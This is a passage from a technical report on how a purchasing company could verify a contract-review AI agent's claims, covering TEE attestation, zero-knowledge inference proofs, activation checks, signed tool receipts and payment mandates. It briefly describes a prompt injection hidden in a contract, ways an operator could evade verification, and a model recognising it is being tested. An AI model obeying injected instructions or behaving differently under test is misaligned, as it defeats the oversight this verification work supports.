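Repeating the full audit after every change would be expensive. But if firm F changed its prompt every week and commissioned one audit a year, the audited version would be in service for about one week in 52. Firm F could instead commit to telling the auditor about every change, and the auditor could decide which ones needed new tests. At the next visit, the auditor could check these notices against firm F's code change records. This would reveal a missing notice, but possibly months after the client had relied on the old report.

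An auditor could also examine how firm F makes changes. If firm F always tested new prompts on a good set of marked contracts before putting them into service, and couldn't easily skip the test, the client would have some reason to trust versions the auditor had never seen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a related approach with AI developers. METR assessed each company, including how it used and monitored AI internally, and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically rather than tied to a model release.

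The auditor could also keep a secret set of marked contracts and send a few each week through an ordinary customer account. The client would then learn about a serious drop in accuracy within weeks. To know which version was handling its own contract at that moment, the client would still need evidence from the machine running the agent.

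## What hardware attestation can prove about a running agent

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement of which program they loaded. In a procedure called remote attestation, a client checks this statement over the network before it sends anything confidential. The purchasing company could use it to check whether the version about to receive the contract is the one the auditor examined, which the audit report alone does not show.

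### How remote attestation works

The protected area of the processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The chip encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrator normally can't read the data the program inside is using. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use TEEs for biometric login and that cloud companies offer them as "confidential computing".

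*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the usual vocabulary for attestation. The attester, here firm F's machine, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares this evidence with reference values, such as the hash of an approved program, and with endorsements, such as the chip maker's statement that the chip is genuine. The relying party, here the purchasing agent, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the attester. The purchasing agent could also act as the verifier, since one party can have several roles. The RFC is informational and doesn't prescribe a format for the evidence.

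In a typical exchange, with the key handling that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use in *Attestable Audits*, the steps would be:

1. Firm F starts the review agent in a TEE, and the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The software creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
3. The purchasing agent sends a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
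4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and the public key.
5. The verifier checks that a genuine chip signed the report, that the nonce is the one the client just sent, and that the measurement matches an approved value.
6. If all three checks pass, the purchasing agent uses the public key to agree on a session key with the software, and encrypts the contract with it.

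The nonce prevents firm F from replaying a report that its machine produced last March, before a change of software. The public key prevents firm F from using one honest TEE to answer clients' challenges while processing their contracts on an ordinary server, because that server couldn't decrypt the contracts.

The measurement usually has several layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core before starting it. The core could then measure an application, such as the review agent. A measurement can be trusted only if the layers before it are sound, because a tampered operating system could report a false hash for the agent.

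*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says only that a successful check shows the remote system "was launched with the approved software state". If the review agent downloads its system prompt from another server after it starts, firm F could change the prompt every day without changing the measurement. To prevent this, firm F would have to include the prompt in the software that the chip measures, or have the measured software hash the prompt and add the hash to the report.

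*EnclaveX* (2026) extends measurement beyond the machine's launch. A module in the operating system measures machine-learning applications at runtime, and a separate service releases secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, only to applications that pass.

### The five claims

Attestation provides little evidence for claim 1, that firm F runs the agent. The chip's signature identifies a chip and a program, and anyone with a copy of firm F's software could run it on a rented machine and get the same measurement. To know whom to hold responsible, the client still needs firm F's own signature, for instance on an Agent Card that lists the approved measurement.

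Attestation can give much better evidence for claim 2, that the agent uses model M, than any test of the outputs can. If M's weights are inside the TEE, the measured software can hash them, and the client can compare the result with the hash of M's published weights. Even an 8-bit version of M, which the statistical tests mostly failed to detect, would have a different hash. If M is a closed model, its maker would have to supply the hash.

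If firm F rents M over the internet, firm F's TEE covers only the code that sends the requests. The maker would need its own TEE, and the review agent could check the maker's attestation before passing on any text. The client could rely on this check without performing it, because the review agent's measurement would include the code that does. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for devices with several parts, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the others.

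Claim 3 is that the agent's only tool is a legal database. The measured code includes the list of tools the control loop can call, so an auditor's findings from reading that code apply to every run with the same measurement. But the database is outside the TEE. Its owner could log every search, return an outdated judgment or take the database offline without changing the review agent's measurement.

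Attestation helps most with claim 4, that firm F deletes the contract and shares it with nobody, which the client can't establish by observing the agent from outside. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each user's session runs in a new enclave (another word for a TEE) with blank memory and no permanent storage. Firm F's ordinary servers might keep the encrypted message containing the contract, and even copy it to tape, but firm F would never have had the key to open it, and the enclave's copy of the key would disappear at shutdown.

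This works only if the approved code never sends the contract anywhere else in readable form. Somebody has to check the code for error logs, crash reports and searches that quote whole clauses. The check would also reveal hidden human labour of the kind prosecutors allege at the shopping app Nate, because the code would have to send the contract out of the TEE for a person to read it.

Attestation alone provides no evidence for claim 5, the 95% recall figure, because a review agent that misses half of the unfavourable clauses can still have a valid hash. The client can connect the hash to a level of quality only if somebody has tested the software with that hash and published the result in a form the client can trust.

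### Attaching a test score to a hash

Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol for an auditor and a model provider who don't trust each other. The auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the provider could train the model on them. The provider doesn't want to reveal the weights.

The provider and the auditor first check the attestation of a TEE that runs publicly known software. The provider then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that neither party's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It outputs one overall score and publishes a signed attestation in a public log, linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

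When a user later wants to use the model, another TEE retrieves this attestation, loads the model and compares the hashes, stopping if they differ. If they match, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model, prompt, answer and score. The user could show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

Firm F could use the same method for its complete agent. An auditor would supply 300 marked contracts and firm F would supply its prompts and code, and neither would see the other's material. The purchasing agent would learn that the software about to read its contract had found, say, 96% of the unfavourable clauses in the auditor's set. But the prototype tested only a bare model, and an agent that calls an outside database would be harder to test in a sealed environment.

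The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues chose a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, to save memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations, and compared four set-ups:

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
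|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of unprotected cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine, some of whose cores the model couldn't use. Most of the expense came from running the model without a GPU, the usual processor for language models. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for the unprotected processor. Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU.

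Not counting the time to read the contract, the enclave would take about 18 minutes to write a table of 2,000 tokens, compared with 10 seconds on the GPU. The table would cost about 12 cents instead of a quarter of a cent. The purchasing company would hardly notice the price, but the delay would be noticeable, and probably also the lower quality of a model small enough to fit in the enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with TEE features to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they didn't measure it, and they noted that models too large for a single protected GPU would still be a problem. The GPU also has to be part of the protected system, or the contract would be exposed on its way there. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a design for this, the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents in one protected virtual machine and encrypts everything that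 passes between the processor's memory and the GPU's.

The protocol includes an optional first step for models too large to audit in a TEE. The TEE makes a compressed copy of the model and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. The provider can then audit the copy and serve the original. Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit of the copy a valid approximation, but the signed statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike. In their results, the 4-bit model in the TEE scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge than the 16-bit model on the GPU, though a difference in how much text the models could process at once also contributed. A client should prefer a score for the exact version that will do its work.

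An attested score also has the usual limits of a test. The auditor's contracts may not resemble the client's, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

### Secret code and frequent updates

The measurement that the purchasing agent receives is a string of digits it can't interpret by itself. It needs a list of approved values from someone who knows which software each value belongs to.

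The most open solution is to publish the software. Schnabl and colleagues publish their enclave's base image and build instructions, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the hash. They liken this to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's cloud system for private AI processing. This check works only if the same source code always produces identical bytes, which takes some care because build tools often insert details such as the date.

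Firm F would probably refuse to publish its prompts and checklists, but it could show them to an auditor. The auditor would read the code, build the software, compute the measurement and sign a statement linking the measurement to the findings. The client wouldn't need to see the code. It would have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty, as with an ordinary audit report, but it would no longer have to trust firm F to keep running the audited version.

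In the earlier example, the auditor found a recall of 96% on 3 March, and the next day firm F told the agent to list only the ten most serious clauses. If the measurement includes the prompt, the new sentence changes the hash. The purchasing agent's verifier finds no auditor's signature for the new hash, so the purchasing agent does not share the contract.

It would do the same if firm F had only corrected a spelling mistake. A firm that edits its prompt every week would need 52 approvals a year, and its clients would be locked out whenever the auditor fell behind. Firm F might then delay security fixes, or leave the prompt out of the measurement to avoid needing approval.

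Firm F could reduce the work by having the TEE report separate hashes for the code, the prompt, the model and the deletion settings. After a change to the prompt, the auditor's findings on tools and storage could remain valid, and only the recall would need a new test. The TEE could run this test automatically on the auditor's secret contracts. At the prototype's speed and price, writing 300 tables of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $35 and take almost four days on one machine. Reading the contracts would add to the cost and the time, but a weekly test would be feasible even on this slow hardware.

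The auditor also needs a way to withdraw approvals. If it discovers in June that the March version leaks clauses into an error log, firm F could still run that version and present a valid measurement with a valid signature. The client therefore has to check for withdrawals each time.

### Workload identity

Many companies give their running services cryptographic identities, often with a framework called SPIFFE. These identities are easy to confuse with attestation of the software.

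Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes how Kagenti, software for managing agents on computing clusters, combines SPIFFE with A2A. Each service has a name made up of its trust domain, its section of the cluster and the account it runs under. When an agent starts, a helper program obtains a certificate for this name and uses it to sign the Agent Card. Kagenti then checks that this service is the one allowed to present that card. If the check fails, Kagenti logs a warning or marks the card as untrusted, depending on its settings. If it marks the card as untrusted, it can also cut off the service's traffic.

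This prevents an intruder in firm F's cluster from setting up a second "review agent" under another account. But Red Hat acknowledges that an attacker who controlled the build system could insert an altered card into the genuine service, and the check would still pass. Its developers are exploring a further signature, added at build time, to close this gap. *Who Governs the Machine?* notes more broadly that an agent can present a valid SPIFFE identity while running a compromised model.

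An outside client also can't tell from a name which program is running, because firm F assigns the names in its own cluster and can call any program "review agent". A SPIFFE identity helps firm F keep order among its own services, and shows the purchasing company which service firm F has put forward. But the chip produces the hash in an attestation report, and firm F can't change that hash without changing the software.

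### Agent-level designs of 2026

Several recent designs apply identity and attestation to agents as a whole. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of trust to protocols such as A2A. A registry gives each agent an identity card that links its key to its developer, its code package, its operator and the setting in which it runs. Before two agents work together, they go through what the researchers call mutual attestation:

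1. The first agent's kernel, a separate program that holds its private key, checks both identity cards with the registry.
2. The kernel generates a random number, signs it and sends both to the second agent's kernel.
3. The second kernel checks the signature, then generates and signs a random number of its own and sends that back.
4. After checking the reply, the kernels limit the session to permissions that both agents hold, and issue a token to each.

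This exchange proves control of a registered key, which is useful for claim 1, but it isn't remote attestation in the sense of RFC 9334 because no chip measures the running software. The registry checks the hash of the code when it issues the card, and a TEE is one of three options for storing the key. If firm F changed its code the next day but kept the card and the key, the exchange would still succeed.

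The published steps also seem to have two weaknesses. Each kernel signs a number it generated itself, whereas in a normal challenge and response it would sign the number it received. An impostor who had recorded one of the review agent's signed numbers might be able to replay it to a client that had never seen it. The secret the two agents share is a hash of the two numbers and their signatures, so anyone who could read the messages could compute it. An encrypted connection would keep eavesdroppers out, and a full specification could easily correct both weaknesses. Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave formal verification, performance measurements and simulated attacks for later.

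*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, proposes a security layer around the agent. The agent can reach its model, tools and memory only through three adapters that this layer controls. Before a tool runs, the layer determines what the tool may do and has the operating system block everything else. Firm F could permit access only to the legal database. If a supplier then hid an instruction in a contract telling the agent to email the text to someone, the layer should block the email even if the model tried to send it.

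This would make claim 3 more likely to be true, but it wouldn't by itself give the client better evidence. The design protects firm F against a misbehaving agent, but the purchasing company is worried about firm F, which installs and configures the layer. The client would need attestation of the layer and its settings. AgentKernel's TEE is optional and protects the agent's signing key, so a client that saw a valid signature still wouldn't know which rules were in force.

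The researchers also concede that everyone has to trust a large set of components, including language models that screen inputs and actions. They had not yet tested the system's performance or security under realistic conditions, and they leave it to the deployer to ensure that the agent cannot bypass the adapters.

A design called Omega comes closer to what the purchasing company needs. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this field, Omega measures the agent, its base model, any add-on weights and its tools before they can influence its work. These measurements produce an identity that covers the whole software configuration, and agents include it in their messages so that others can check it before cooperating. Another design, CrossGuard, addresses the case where the two agents use different makes of chip. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that it lets protected programs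 on Intel and AMD processors verify each other.

Even a complete measurement does not show what a flexible agent will do with a particular task. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system that attests to the conduct of agents on high-performance computers. It checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorized job. For the review agent, one such limit might be that it opens connections only to the database while a contract is in memory.

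| Design | What a client would learn | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | The hash of the model in a TEE and its test score | A prototype with measured costs |
| Kagenti with SPIFFE | Which named service signed the card | Working software, still in development |
| InterSAGE | That the agent controls a registered key | A protocol design without measurements |
| AgentKernel | Which agent's key signed a record of actions | An architecture, with testing still to come |

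### Trust in the chip

Attestation replaces trust in firm F with trust in the company that makes the TEE. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon supplies both the protected hardware and the cloud it runs in, so the evidence gives no protection against Amazon itself. Most clients are still better off, because Amazon has little interest in one company's penalty clauses and could lose a lot of business if it were caught reading them, while firm F might profit from what it learns.

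Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each user can rely on the one they trust. They point out that this makes secrets less safe, because a single broken TEE can leak the model or the test. If two technologies each had an independent 5% chance of being broken, an attacker would have only a 0.25% chance of being able to forge matching scores on both, but an almost 10% chance of being able to steal the test questions. A client should therefore be more willing to have an audit repeated on several makes of chip than to have its contract copied to all of them.

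Researchers have also broken TEEs in practice. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on AMD processors that extract secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory, attacks that disrupt a protected program with malicious interrupts, and attacks that make two memory addresses point to the same location. A chip under attack can still sign a correct report about the software it loaded, so *AI Identity* goes too far when it describes attestation as proof that an agent runs unmodified code "in an uncompromised environment".

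Chip makers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The measurement covers the firmware as well as the agent, so a verifier can reject machines that haven't installed the fix. This protects future contracts, but not those that an attacker read before the flaw became known. New firmware may not be able to fix flaws in the hardware itself.

The risk of a physical attack depends on who has access to the machine. If firm F owns the server, its staff could attach equipment to the memory, and the client should check whether the chip maker's security promises cover that. If firm F rents the server from a large cloud company, its staff probably can't touch the hardware, and an attack would need help from someone at the cloud company. An attacker is unlikely to go to that much effort over an ordinary supply contract, but might for merger plans.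 A client unwilling to rely on any chip maker would need a cryptographic proof of the computation itself, which Schnabl and colleagues describe as slower by orders of magnitude.

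## What cryptographic proofs and signed records can prove

A client can check the mathematics of a cryptographic proof itself, without relying on a chip maker. Proofs for large models have come to take much less computation since 2024, but they cover only what the model computed. For tool calls, payments and the agent's attributes, the client has to rely on signed records.

### How an operator proves an answer

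The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string of digits that fixes the weights without revealing them. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a Merkle root as the commitment. The operator splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left.

For each request, the operator returns the answer with a proof that the weights it committed to produce that answer from the given input. The proof system must be sound, meaning a false claim almost never passes. If it is also zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

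A verifier can check a long calculation without repeating it. A language model's computation is mostly multiplication of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose firm F claims that Y = WX, where W contains the weights. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares Yr with W(Xr). The two always match if Y is correct and almost never match if it is wrong. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

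*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor can't do this check with only a commitment to secret weights. Zero-knowledge systems can check values without revealing them, but the operator must do much more work.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Wang proves the layers separately:

1. The operator runs the model and commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
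2. For each layer, it proves that the output follows from the input and the layer's weights, and that these weights belong to the published root.
3. The client checks every proof, and checks that each layer's output commitment is the next layer's input commitment.

For a model with 32 layers, Wang calculates that a false answer would pass with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof applies to a slightly altered model, because Wang replaces functions such as exponentials with tables of 65,536 precomputed values. In tests, this had no measurable effect on the quality of the model's predictions.

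A valid proof doesn't show that the committed weights are M's. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the verifier accepts whenever *some* weights match the commitment and produce the answer in the declared architecture. An operator could therefore commit to weights that need almost no computation and still produce valid proofs. As with attestation, the client needs a reference value, computed from M's published weights or supplied by M's maker.

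The proof also hides nothing from the operator. Wang notes that the provider sees the prompt in readable form, as with any ordinary service. Even a perfect proof of claim 2, that the agent uses model M, would therefore not help a client verify claim 4, on deletion and sharing.

### What a proof costs

In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove a run of LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lists a verification time of 3.95 seconds for that proof.

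Some later papers make zkLLM look less practical than it was. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) multiplied its times by 2,000 and concluded that an answer of 2,000 tokens would need about 23 days for the commitment to the weights and 18 for the proof. This seems far too pessimistic. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, which gives 803 seconds only if the run covered about 2,048 tokens. An operator can wait until the answer is finished and prove all of it in one pass. The operator can also make the commitment once and reuse it, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes in its work on proving training rather than answers.

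*Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token for Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. That is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because of a faster processor. *Sable* also guarantees less, since it isn't zero-knowledge and so doesn't hide the weights. FlashProve, a competing system, hides them and reports a similar rate for a larger model, but only for texts of 1,024 tokens.

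Smaller models on ordinary processors can take longer to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on texts of only 16 tokens. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 cut proving time by less than 2% for the smallest version, so compressing a model reduces the resources needed to run it but hardly shortens the proving.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
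|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 803 s for about 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 104 s for 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 526 s for 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads |
| Wang | GPT-2 Small | About 14 minutes (projected) | GPU |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | About 0.015 to 0.024 s per token | GPU |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published systems and found that proving took about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Two of the systems also had reported times for running the model without a proof, and proving was 10 to 1,000 times slower.

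If the contract has 20,000 tokens and the table of clauses has 2,000, proving one pass over both would take six to nine minutes at *Sable*'s rate. It would probably take longer in practice, because the work of relating each token to the earlier ones grows faster than the length of the text. A company that expects its table within the hour could accept that delay.

The client has little work to do. Wang's proofs for a model with 12 layers total about 83 kilobytes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that pads every proof to 8 mebibytes. A laptop processor checked one of these proofs in about 10 milliseconds, though only for a small test calculation.

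### Recomputing part of the work

A verifier that has M's weights can run M and compare the results, which takes far less computation than producing a cryptographic proof. The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. When results are rounded to three significant digits, (1000 − 1000) + 0.4 is 0.4, but 1000 + (−1000 + 0.4) is 0, because −999.6 rounds to −1000.

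Busy servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order of arithmetic operations. *MarginGate* (2026) found that group size alone changed 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens in two Llama models. If 0.4% of tokens change independently, a table of 2,000 tokens has a 0.03% chance of coming out the same twice. Software can prevent this, for example by rechecking tokens in a fixed order before releasing them, as *LLM-42* (2026) does. But the operator and the verifier would have to agree on the software and the hardware.

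TOPLOC tolerates the differences instead. It uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a text:

1. Every 32 tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer, since rounding affects large values least.
2. It encodes them in 258 bytes and sends these with the answer.
3. The verifier runs M over the finished text, recomputes the activations and compares. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, their size), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

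Honest runs on different processors and software had at most 28 mismatches. Runs with hidden instructions added to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, had at least 67, and runs with a different model had at least 125. TOPLOC's limit of 38 therefore produced no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose that limit after looking at error data from the same experiments, so a client should expect some errors elsewhere.

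The verifier's pass took 81 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. This pass is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. *TensorCommitments* reports 12 milliseconds for its own method, which checks only selected layers and can miss changes in the other layers.

TOPLOC is weaker at detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculations. They also acknowledge that an operator could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the real M on it, which would produce genuine activations for text that M didn't generate.

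Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, address this by checking the choice of words. The random numbers that a model uses to pick tokens come from a starting value called a seed. If the verifier knows the seed, it can compute a score for every possible token:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's own score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number from the seed. The model picks the token with the highest z. The verifier then measures how far the operator's token falls below the best one:

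δ = z(verifier's token) − z(operator's token)

Suppose the verifier's highest-scoring token is "liability", at 7.2. Rounding could explain why the operator sent "obligation", which scored 7.1, but it probably couldn't explain a token that scored 3.0.

When machines ran the model as specified, more than 98% of their tokens matched exactly. Averaging δ over about 300 tokens separated 4-bit versions of three models from the originals almost perfectly. A subtler saving, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model on mixed hardware, the basic version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

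The operator sends nothing extra except the seed. Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that compares compressed activations. It needed only two tokens to detect a 4-bit model but, like TOPLOC, doesn't show which model wrote the text. They argue that faking the activations would take an operator as much compute as running the real M. That seems too strong, since they also report that processing a finished text is often three to five times as efficient as generating one.

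*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) reduces the verifier's work further. The operator commits to every activation in the run. The verifier then picks a random value in the output, checks that it follows from the values that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and repeats the check back to the input. The verifier checks a whole path because a substitute model's activations often differ noticeably only in the late layers, which a single random check might miss.

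This takes the operator milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues never saw a very different model pass, but their formal guarantee covers only a substitute that behaves very differently from M. They tried several ways to forge the activations and all failed, which doesn't rule out a better forgery.

### Who can run these checks

To use TOPLOC or DiFR, the verifier needs M's weights and enough hardware to run M. A purchasing company could rent the hardware and check a sample of its contracts if M's weights are public. If they are not, only M's maker, or an auditor the maker trusts, could run the check. If firm F rents M from another company, that company would have to supply the seed or the activations.

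The verifier also needs the whole prompt. In TOPLOC's tests, a short hidden instruction was enough to make the check fail. The client doesn't know the review agent's system prompt, so these methods suit an auditor who has firm F's prompts better than they suit the client.

The client doesn't need the weights to check a zero-knowledge proof. Wang's design can also hide the input behind a commitment, which would protect the system prompt. The client would then need another proof that the hidden input contained its contract.

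*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to audit closed models. The provider publishes a hash of its model and logs about one kilobyte per token. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer, waits for each answer, and then identifies itself and demands a proof, so the provider can't single out these requests in advance. The proofs take a lot of compute, but the provider needs to produce them for only a few requests.

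### Signed receipts from tools

A review involves more than one model call. If the agent made forty calls and reread the contract in each, proving them all at *Sable*'s rate would take four to six hours. The proofs would show that each output followed from its input, but not where the input came from or where firm F sent the output. The legal database's reply comes from another company's computer, so no calculation at firm F can prove that it is genuine, and the database would have to sign it.

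The value of a signed receipt depends on who holds the key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call, with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened. This protects firm F against its own model, but it doesn't protect the client against firm F, whose software holds the key. The same key is used to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one.

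Signatures from AI companies have a similar limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four vendors sign their models' tool calls or reasoning. Anthropic, for example, signs Claude's reasoning so that its own systems can recognise the text when a customer sends it back, but an outsider can't use the signature to verify where the text came from.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign the receipt. It also notes that the IETF working group on signed supply-chain records had no draft covering agents' tool calls, so each project has its own format.

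In the contract review, a receipt from the database could work like this:

1. The purchasing agent includes a nonce (a fresh random number) with its task.
2. The review agent passes this number to the legal database with its search.
3. The database signs a receipt containing the number, the time, and hashes of the query and the reply.
4. Firm F returns the query, the reply and the receipt along with the table. The purchasing agent recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the database's public key.

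The purchasing company then knows that the database received this query and gave this reply during this task. As in attestation, the nonce prevents firm F from reusing an old receipt. If firm F also proved its model call, the client could check that the reply was part of M's input.

The receipt does not show whether anyone else received the contract. Firm F could send the full text to a data broker a second later, and the database's signature would still be valid.

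### Append-only logs and missing entries

If firm F alters or deletes receipts after a dispute begins, an append-only log makes this detectable. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) stores signed tool receipts in a Merkle log, which combines them into one root in the same way as the blocks of weights. If the purchasing company saves the root on Monday, firm F can add entries on Tuesday and prove that the new log still contains all of Monday's. The proof fails if firm F has changed or removed any of Monday's entries.

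Firm F could also keep two logs and show a different one to each client. Clients can detect this by comparing roots, or prevent it by accepting only roots that an independent party has signed.

A log can't show that firm F recorded everything. If the entries are numbered 1 to 40, the client can notice if number 17 is missing, but a call that firm F never logged leaves no gap. This completeness problem matters most for the negative claims, 3 and 4, because no collection of receipts can prove there were no other calls.

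The client could compare the receipts with the legal database's own records. But this works only for recipients the client knows about, and a data broker that secretly bought the contract wouldn't volunteer a receipt.

Firm F could instead send all of its agent's traffic through a gateway that records every call. *Notarized Agents* describes a commercial product that does this for MCP, but the operator controls the gateway and could route a call around it. The client would need evidence that the agent could not make calls any other way, such as a TEE attestation of software whose code an auditor had read. Records from Eon's provenance extension can also be incomplete, because the agent that answers decides which sources to list.

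### What the buyer approved

If the review agent charges a fee, the purchasing company also needs a record of what it allowed its own agent to spend. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, uses signed statements called mandates for this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it pays. If the buyer isn't present at the time of purchase, the process has four steps:

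1. The buyer signs "open" mandates that set limits, for example contract reviews from firm F for up to $50 each, valid until Friday. They include the purchasing agent's public key. The screen on which the buyer approves them must run on ordinary code, not a language model.
2. Firm F signs an offer for one review at $45.
3. The purchasing agent signs "closed" mandates that contain a hash of this offer.
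4. Firm F and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the buyer's limits, and each side returns a signed receipt.

In a dispute, the hashes show which offer, mandates and receipts belong together. If the agent had bought a $500 review, the buyer could prove that the limit was $50, and firm F could not claim that it hadn't seen the limit. The records don't show whether the review was good. They would help with claim 4 only if firm F's signed offer included the promise to delete the contract, and even then they would prove only that firm F made the promise.

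A limit of $50 per review doesn't by itself stop the agent from buying ten reviews. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the seller or payment company rejected the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A payment company that tracked used mandates could enforce the rule more reliably.

AP2 also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another. *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026), an IETF draft by a Google engineer, proposes a format that lets the holder of a signed credential pass limited authority to someone else, and agents are a main use.

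### Disclosing part of an Agent Card

An operator may want to prove some facts about its agent without publishing all of them. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) describes a way to do this for A2A's Agent Cards. It was an individual IETF draft, not an adopted standard, and has since expired. The IETF lists a newer draft, "agent-sd-card", as its replacement.

In the expired version, an agent registry signs a card on which some fields appear only as hashes. The registry adds a random string called a salt to each of these fields before hashing it, so a stranger can't hash likely values, such as the names of well-known companies, and look for a match. To disclose a field, the agent sends the field's value and salt to the client, which hashes them and checks that the result is on the signed card. The agent also signs a short message naming the client and the time, which proves that it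 holds the key on the card. Clients must reject messages more than five minutes old, so an eavesdropper can't reuse one later.

Firm F could use this to show its skills to everyone but its security arrangements only to customers. The draft also claims that different clients couldn't tell they were dealing with the same agent. This seems wrong for the cards it describes, because every card openly includes the agent's name, address and a permanent identifier.

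A disclosed field is only as reliable as the registry's checks, which the draft leaves to each registry. The agent also chooses what to reveal. If the card had a field for subcontractors, firm F could leave it hidden, and the client would see only a hash.

### Evidence that arrives after the contract

Most of this evidence doesn't exist until the client has sent the contract. The purchasing agent can refuse to pay for a table that comes without a valid proof, but by then firm F has read the contract. AP2's limits take effect before any money moves, but they protect the buyer from overspending by its own agent, not from firm F. Attestation is more useful here because the client can check it before sending anything.

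Later evidence can still discourage cheating if it leads to a penalty. Suppose cheating gains the operator an amount g, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is L. An operator that cares only about money has no reason to cheat if

p × L > g

If a cheaper model saves firm F $1 per review, and an auditor demands proofs for 1% of reviews at random, any penalty above $100 is enough to make using the cheaper model unprofitable. Anchuri and colleagues recommend their method for providers that answer many requests and lose money if a client catches them cheating.

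The calculation is much less favourable when a firm secretly keeps a copy of a contract. If the copy is worth $1,000 to firm F and F has a one in 10,000 chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to deter it. A signed promise to delete the contract would help the purchasing company win its case, but a small firm couldn't pay that much, so raising the penalty to that level wouldn't deter it.
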